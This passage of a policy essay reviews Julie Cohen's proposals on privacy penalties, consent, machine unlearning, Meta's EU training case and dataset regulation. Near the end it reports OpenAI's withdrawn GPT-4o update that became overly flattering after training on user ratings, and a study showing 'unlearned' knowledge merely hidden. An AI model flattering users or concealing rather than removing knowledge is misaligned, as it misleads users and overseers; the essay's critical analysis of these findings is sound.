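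Finally, executives and directors could have to pay penalties personally. Criminal charges usually require proof of intent, which is hard to establish inside a large company, so Cohen prefers to adapt the rules that sometimes let courts hold owners personally liable for a company's debts. She thinks this liability is especially appropriate for founders with extra voting power, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and would allow it even without proof that they knew of the violation.

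Cohen's main example of a penalty that didn't work is the FTC's $5 billion fine against Facebook, which followed the revelation that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. She writes that the fine represented "only a month's worth of earnings". This is wrong if "earnings" means profit, as it normally does. Facebook reported revenue of $55.8 billion and profit of $22.1 billion for 2018, so the fine equalled about one month's revenue but 2.7 months' profit. Her broader point still holds, since Facebook made $18.5 billion in profit in 2019 even after accounting for the fine. States may now be willing to ask for more. New Mexico has sought $35–40 billion from Meta after a jury found that it had misrepresented its privacy practices, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*. Meta argued for at most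 $3.45 billion.

### What changed after 2021

Cohen wrote that the FTC could seek disgorgement in some cases, adding "For now" in a footnote. A month later, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the provision the agency had long relied on let it seek court orders against unlawful conduct, but not orders making violators hand back money. The FTC can still seek money by slower routes, for example after winning an administrative case. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, and it could fine Facebook only because the company had broken an earlier order.

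*TransUnion* restricted private lawsuits, while *AMG* weakened the public enforcement that Cohen prefers. Congress could reverse *AMG* by amending the FTC's statute. It can't reverse *TransUnion* by statute because that ruling rests on the Constitution, but the ruling doesn't stop a government agency from suing. The two decisions strengthen the case for building up public enforcement, if Congress acts.

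In *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, a Georgetown paper of July 2026, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues leave private suits aside and ask Congress to give agencies express power to order the redesign of harmful products. The process would follow the model of a product recall. The company would first propose its own repair, the agency could reject it, and a company with no acceptable plan could lose the right to sell the product. Under this approach, the FTC could have sought changes to Facebook's SDK in the Flo case instead of only making Flo ask permission.

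All but the smallest companies would also have to document how they implement their policies in code. Flo's documentation would have included both a promise of confidentiality and a function that sent users' answers to Facebook.

The 2026 paper goes further on personal liability than the 2021 essay. In industries with a record of serious harm, executives would be strictly liable for their company's violations, so ignorance would be no defence. Agencies could also charge managers who knew of a severe risk and helped to create it, though having formally objected would be a defence. Investors could face charges if they had demanded an unlawful business model. For the worst violations and for repeat offenders, Congress would set minimum penalties that agencies couldn't bargain away.

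Strict liability is the hardest of these to defend, because it could punish an executive who had taken every reasonable precaution. The paper also reports that a British scheme for holding senior financial managers responsible has led to few cases against individuals and low penalties. It concludes that such a scheme needs clearer standards and firmer enforcement. It also accepts that none of its proposals will work unless Congress gives the agencies more money.

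### Free speech and Bambauer's alternative

Companies would probably challenge the new rules under the First Amendment, arguing that passing on facts about people is a form of speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing without the doctors' consent.

Cohen and her co-authors suggested in 2025 that data flow restrictions may survive such challenges better because they can be neutral about content. That is plausible for one of their examples, a limit on how often people can forward a message, but less so for a ban on sending pregnancy data, which singles out a subject, as Vermont's law did. A stronger defence of the ban would be that the SDK was secretly recording a private exchange, which California has long prohibited. But this defence weakens once the user has agreed to the sharing,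 and Cohen wants her rules to apply even then. Courts upheld the national do-not-call list partly because each person chooses whether to join it. Taking individual choice out of privacy law may therefore make the law harder to defend in court.

Bambauer also rejects treating personal data as property and wants public bodies, not the people the data describes, to decide which uses are wrong. But she starts from the opposite default. She thinks nobody has an automatic right to stop others from collecting information about them, but everyone deserves protection from unjustified risks of physical, economic or dignitary harm. Lawmakers would define zones of privacy, where processing is always unlawful, and safe harbours, where it's always allowed. Neither would depend on consent. New kinds of processing would be judged against general benchmarks.

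Bambauer and Cohen could well agree to put Flo's sharing of pregnancy data with advertisers in a forbidden zone and its fault reports in a safe harbour. They differ more over data flows that nobody has yet shown to be harmful. Bambauer would leave more room for processing that benefits the company or other people, while Cohen would have regulators set requirements before harm appears. Safe harbours would give small developers a certainty that adjustable rules can't. But Bambauer's approach depends on foreseeing the harm. In 2016 it would have been hard to say what a woman risked by Facebook knowing the day of her cycle. After the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, the same record could have interested a prosecutor.

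## Machine learning: consent to training and control of deployed systems

Flo could stop sending data to Facebook by changing its code. It is harder for a company to honor a withdrawal of consent after it has trained a model on the data. Cohen addresses this problem in one sentence of her 2021 Knight Institute essay, where she writes that it isn't clear what a right to revoke consent means once a model has learned from a large body of data that includes the withdrawn part. She discusses AI more fully in the 2025 Georgetown paper on regulatory design and in an article she wrote alone in 2026.

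### What deletion leaves behind

Suppose an app calculates the average age of its users. If one of them withdraws her consent, the app can subtract her age from the total, divide by the smaller number of users, and get the average it would have had without her.

Deleting a person's record from a database doesn't remove its influence on a neural network already trained on it, because the deletion leaves the network's parameters unchanged. These are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time until the model's predictions fit the examples better. Each adjustment depends on the earlier ones, so the influence of one person's record gets mixed with everyone else's.

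The surest remedy when someone withdraws consent is to retrain the model from scratch without their record. For a large language model this can take months and cost tens of millions of dollars, so developers are unlikely to do it for one person. They can instead collect withdrawals and leave all of that data out of the next full training run, but the old model may stay in use until then.

Researchers have looked for ways to remove data that take less computation than retraining the whole model, known as machine unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' predictions. If the data is in twenty parts, removing one record means retraining only one model. This removes the record's influence, but accuracy can fall when each model sees less data, and the method doesn't suit a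 language model trained as a single whole.

Developers usually try to steer a finished language model away from unwanted material with extra training, which takes little compute but is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tested such methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). With methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The figure rose to 83% when the team compressed the models by storing each parameter less precisely, a common way to run them on cheaper hardware, which showed that much of the knowledge had only been hidden.

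The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to destroy the model itself. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica covered algorithms derived from the Facebook data. In January 2021, two months before Cohen's essay, it announced a settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts but kept them. Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. Similar orders followed in 2022 against the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without parental permission, and in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition.

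In all four cases the FTC alleged that the company had broken the law, so the orders don't give users a general right to have a model deleted when they withdraw consent. The orders also concerned specialised systems. Destroying a general-purpose model that millions of people rely on would cost far more, and a regulator might well hesitate to order it.

### When a minority's consent is enough

Even perfect unlearning would not solve a problem that Cohen and colleagues raised in the 2025 Georgetown paper. They argue that a fairly small share of users can often supply enough data to train a system that affects everyone, so the control that consent gives each person is often illusory.

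Suppose 30% of an app's million users have some trait, such as a tendency to buy on impulse, and the company wants to estimate that share. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share with the trait and n is the number of people sampled. If 10% of users consent at random, the company has 100,000 records and a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. A sample of a million would reduce it to about 0.05. The 900,000 refusals therefore increase the standard error by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

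The company can also find patterns in the consenting users' data, such as impulse buyers shopping late at night, and use those patterns to infer things about people who refused.

But people who consent may differ from those who refuse. Suppose 6% of impulse buyers consent, compared with 12% of everyone else. The company then gets 18,000 impulse buyers among 102,000 records and estimates their share at 17.6% instead of 30%. The standard error is only about 0.12 percentage points, so the estimate looks precise even though it is off by more than 12 points. Getting more people to consent at the same unequal rates wouldn't reduce this bias. The company could correct the estimate if it knew how the two groups differed, but it may not know that.

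The argument is also weaker for rare traits. If one person in 10,000 has an illness, a random tenth of the users includes only about ten people who have it, which is very little to learn from. Language models have to learn a huge number of patterns, so a 90% cut in data would also degrade them more than it degrades an estimate of a single percentage.

So refusals can hurt a company when they are numerous and uneven. This doesn't necessarily help the people who refused, because the company may use the system on them anyway, and the system will probably make more mistakes about them.

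### Meta's training on European users' posts

On 14 April 2025, Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on what adults in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, including photos, comments and reviews, and on their interactions with its AI. Instead of asking for consent, it relied on legitimate interests, a legal basis under the GDPR that the EU's Court of Justice had rejected for Meta's behavioural advertising in 2023.

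A few months earlier, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, had explained how this basis applies to AI. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a company needs a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as developing a chatbot. It must need the personal data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. The interests and rights of the people whose data it uses must not override the company's interest. Safeguards can help a company meet this last test, and Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* notes that the Opinion's examples include an unconditional opt-out from the outset.

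The Opinion leaves a great deal to national regulators. The lawyer Nils Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in it. In 2021, Cohen had criticized European law for similar vagueness.

A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts. It said the matter was urgent because data would be hard to remove from the AI after training, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in a chatbot adapted to regional customs, and saw no sufficiently reliable alternative to using the posts. Anyone could already see them, and Meta had promised to remove some identifying details and let users object.

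In the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the court also conceded much of the case against individual control. It accepted that data could be deleted from the AI later only to a limited extent, so an objection is most effective before training starts. Users had about six weeks to decide. The judges acknowledged that the average user could hardly grasp the technical questions, but said that anyone in doubt was free to object. That freedom is little help to people who missed the notice, since their posts went into the training data by default.

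The right to object also belonged to the account holder, so if a friend posted a photo of someone who had never used Facebook, only the friend could keep it out of the training data. Schools, nurseries and companies couldn't object at all for their accounts. The court thought the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive information about other people would apply only once the person concerned asked for the information to be removed, though heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges weren't entirely sure.

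The court's treatment of older posts is harder to defend. It found that users could have expected AI training only on material posted from 26 June 2024, the date in an earlier Meta announcement. Meta had told users it would take everything they had shared publicly since opening their accounts. The court still dismissed the whole application, finding that users' interests didn't override Meta's.

The law firm Loschelder (2025) points out that the decision is final, but the court reached it in summary proceedings, where Meta had to show only that its account of the facts was more likely than not. The law firm Freshfields (2025) called the ruling convincing in December 2025 and said it matched the views of the Irish regulator and the EDPB. In November, the European Commission had proposed stating expressly in the GDPR that AI developers may rely on legitimate interests. As of late 2026, the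 Cologne ruling still helps Meta, but it doesn't bind courts elsewhere in Europe.

The Opinion also partly answers Cohen's question about withdrawn data. A model counts as anonymous if the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. Developers don't have to undo everything the model learned to meet this test. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the EDPB thinks the earlier breach shouldn't affect the model's later use. This is much more lenient than the FTC's deletion orders, because a company could collect data illegally and still keep what the model learned from it. Regulators can still punish the original breach.

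### Why Cohen would regulate datasets

Privacy law covers only part of the data used to train a model, because some of that data isn't personal. Cohen therefore turns to the datasets themselves in *Public Utility for What?*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology. She calls a very large dataset and the arrangements that feed it a "datastructure" when many other activities come to depend on them. Those arrangements include SDKs like the one in Flo.

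Cohen compares AI policy to the regulation of electricity. A regulator can make sure that everyone has access to the grid at a fair price without asking whether the power comes from coal or wind. Public utility law handles access and price well, but it has dealt badly with where the inputs come from and how the system is designed. She thinks AI policy is repeating this mistake by concentrating on models and their uses. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't reveal its training data, and testing its outputs is at best an indirect way to find problems in that data.

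Cohen is mainly concerned with "simulation", her term for false information that a model presents as fact (usually called hallucination), and "sociopathy", her term for amoral or antisocial output. She traces both to the way online platforms measure what attracts attention and show people more of it, which encourages users to produce similar material. Advertisers and influence campaigns add content designed to persuade. A model trained on this material learns which words and styles occur together, without the context that would help a person recognise a hoax or a sales pitch. Cohen concludes that a model trained on conspiracy theories and hate propaganda can be expected to reproduce them.

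The first of Cohen's four proposals would require developers to disclose where their data came from and how they organised it, though not necessarily its full contents. Some companies already use parts of a voluntary scheme called Datasheets for Datasets, but Cohen wants disclosure to be compulsory and enforced.

The second proposal would restrict three kinds of data at the source, just as regulators remove hazardous chemicals from supply chains. These are behavioural data about engagement, data from paid promotion, and data from coordinated fake activity, such as networks of automated accounts. Regulators would also supervise the use of synthetic (machine-generated) data.

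The third targets the scale of data and energy use. Cohen would fund research on smaller, carefully chosen datasets and stop the government from buying AI that depends on distorted or wasteful ones. She doubts that fines or higher prices would restrain the richest companies and wants stronger penalties, but she doesn't say exactly what they should be.

The last is a research programme on datasets that serve democratic purposes. Researchers would study publicly maintained datasets, learn from institutions such as libraries, and look for ways to protect information systems from authoritarian attacks. She thinks copyright licensing wouldn't achieve this, because much of the low-quality material online is copyrighted too.

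### Does engagement data cause these problems?

Cohen supports her causal claim with examples and reasoning, not an experiment. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (2025), Xing, Hong and colleagues ran a fairly direct test by giving four small language models further training on posts from X (formerly Twitter), using short, very popular posts for one version and longer, less popular ones for another. As the share of popular posts rose from zero to 100%, scores on one reasoning test fell from 74.9 to 57.2. The models also scored higher for narcissism and psychopathy on personality tests, and later training on better material only partly reversed the damage. This is good evidence that engagement-driven data can do harm, but the models were small and no serious developer trains on viral posts alone.

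The evidence on false statements is less favourable to Cohen. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model can produce falsehoods even if its training data contains no errors. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Kalai and colleagues also blame common tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which encourages developers to build models that guess. Cleaning up social media would not make such birthdays predictable or change how the tests are scored.

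Later training, called post-training, also matters a great deal. In 2022, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations and preferences without changing the underlying dataset, and the resulting models made up information about half as often on tasks where they were supposed to use only a supplied text. This counts against Cohen's statement that more powerful models with more data are "virtually certain" to make both problems worse while developers neglect the quality of their datasets.

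Studies of data filtering give mixed support to Cohen's preference for acting early. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed material useful for biological weapons from the training data, and the resulting models resisted later attempts to teach them the subject far better than models with safeguards added after training. But Li and colleagues found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that including some toxic posts from the forum 4chan made a small model's toxicity easier to remove later, apparently because the model represented toxicity more clearly. A ban on such data, modelled on rules for chemicals that are dangerous in any amount, could therefore backfire.

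Post-training can also reward engagement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too eager to please. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it concluded that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Cohen's suspicion of data that rewards whatever people like seems right here, even though the data came from the chatbot's own users instead of social media.

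Engagement data seems to be one of several causes of these problems. Of the four proposals, disclosure has the strongest case, partly because outsiders can't test her claim on the leading models without knowing their training data.

### Oversight once a system is in use

Cohen and colleagues proposed continuous adversarial testing in the 2025 Georgetown paper. A company would have to notify regulators before it launched a system, put it to a new use or changed it significantly. Government experts and approved outside researchers would then try to make the system fail, using both standard tests and open-ended attempts to find unpredicted problems. They would repeat the tests as the system's uses changed, and passing wouldn't count as a seal of approval. Regulators could demand restrictions before release, whereas OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update only after it had reached users.

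Deciding which changes are significant is difficult. Companies alter their systems constantly, so testing every update would cause long delays, but a loose definition of "significant" would let important changes go untested. A change to a reward signal might seem minor and still alter how a chatbot treats millions of people.

The Georgetown paper's other proposal borrows from the rules for research on people. In 2012, Facebook changed the mix of emotional posts that nearly 700,000 users saw, to test whether this would change the mood of their own posts. Few of them knew until the study appeared in 2014. University researchers planning a similar study normally need approval from an ethics board, which can allow a study without consent in some cases but must first examine the possible harms. The proposal would apply the same idea to companies, so that outside review protects people where asking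 each of them isn't practical.

Ethics boards usually review individual experiments, but many digital systems adjust themselves continuously. A video app might keep changing its recommendations to increase viewing time without anyone designing an experiment. The paper would therefore cover continuous optimisation as well as A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different groups.

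Companies would record their experiments and optimisation processes in a registry, including what they were changing and for whom. Regulators, researchers and the public would get different levels of access, as with registries of clinical trials. A regulator could order the video app to change its target or stop the process. The largest platforms and models would also need control groups of users whose version the company did not change. If heavy users of the app started sleeping badly, a control group would help show whether the recommendations were the cause.

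As written, the registry would cover every experiment on users, including tests of a button's colour, and thousands of trivial entries could make the important ones hard to find. Research ethics rules already exempt some low-risk studies, and a similar exemption would make sense here. Companies would probably describe risky experiments as harmless to qualify for it, so regulators would need the power to check those descriptions.
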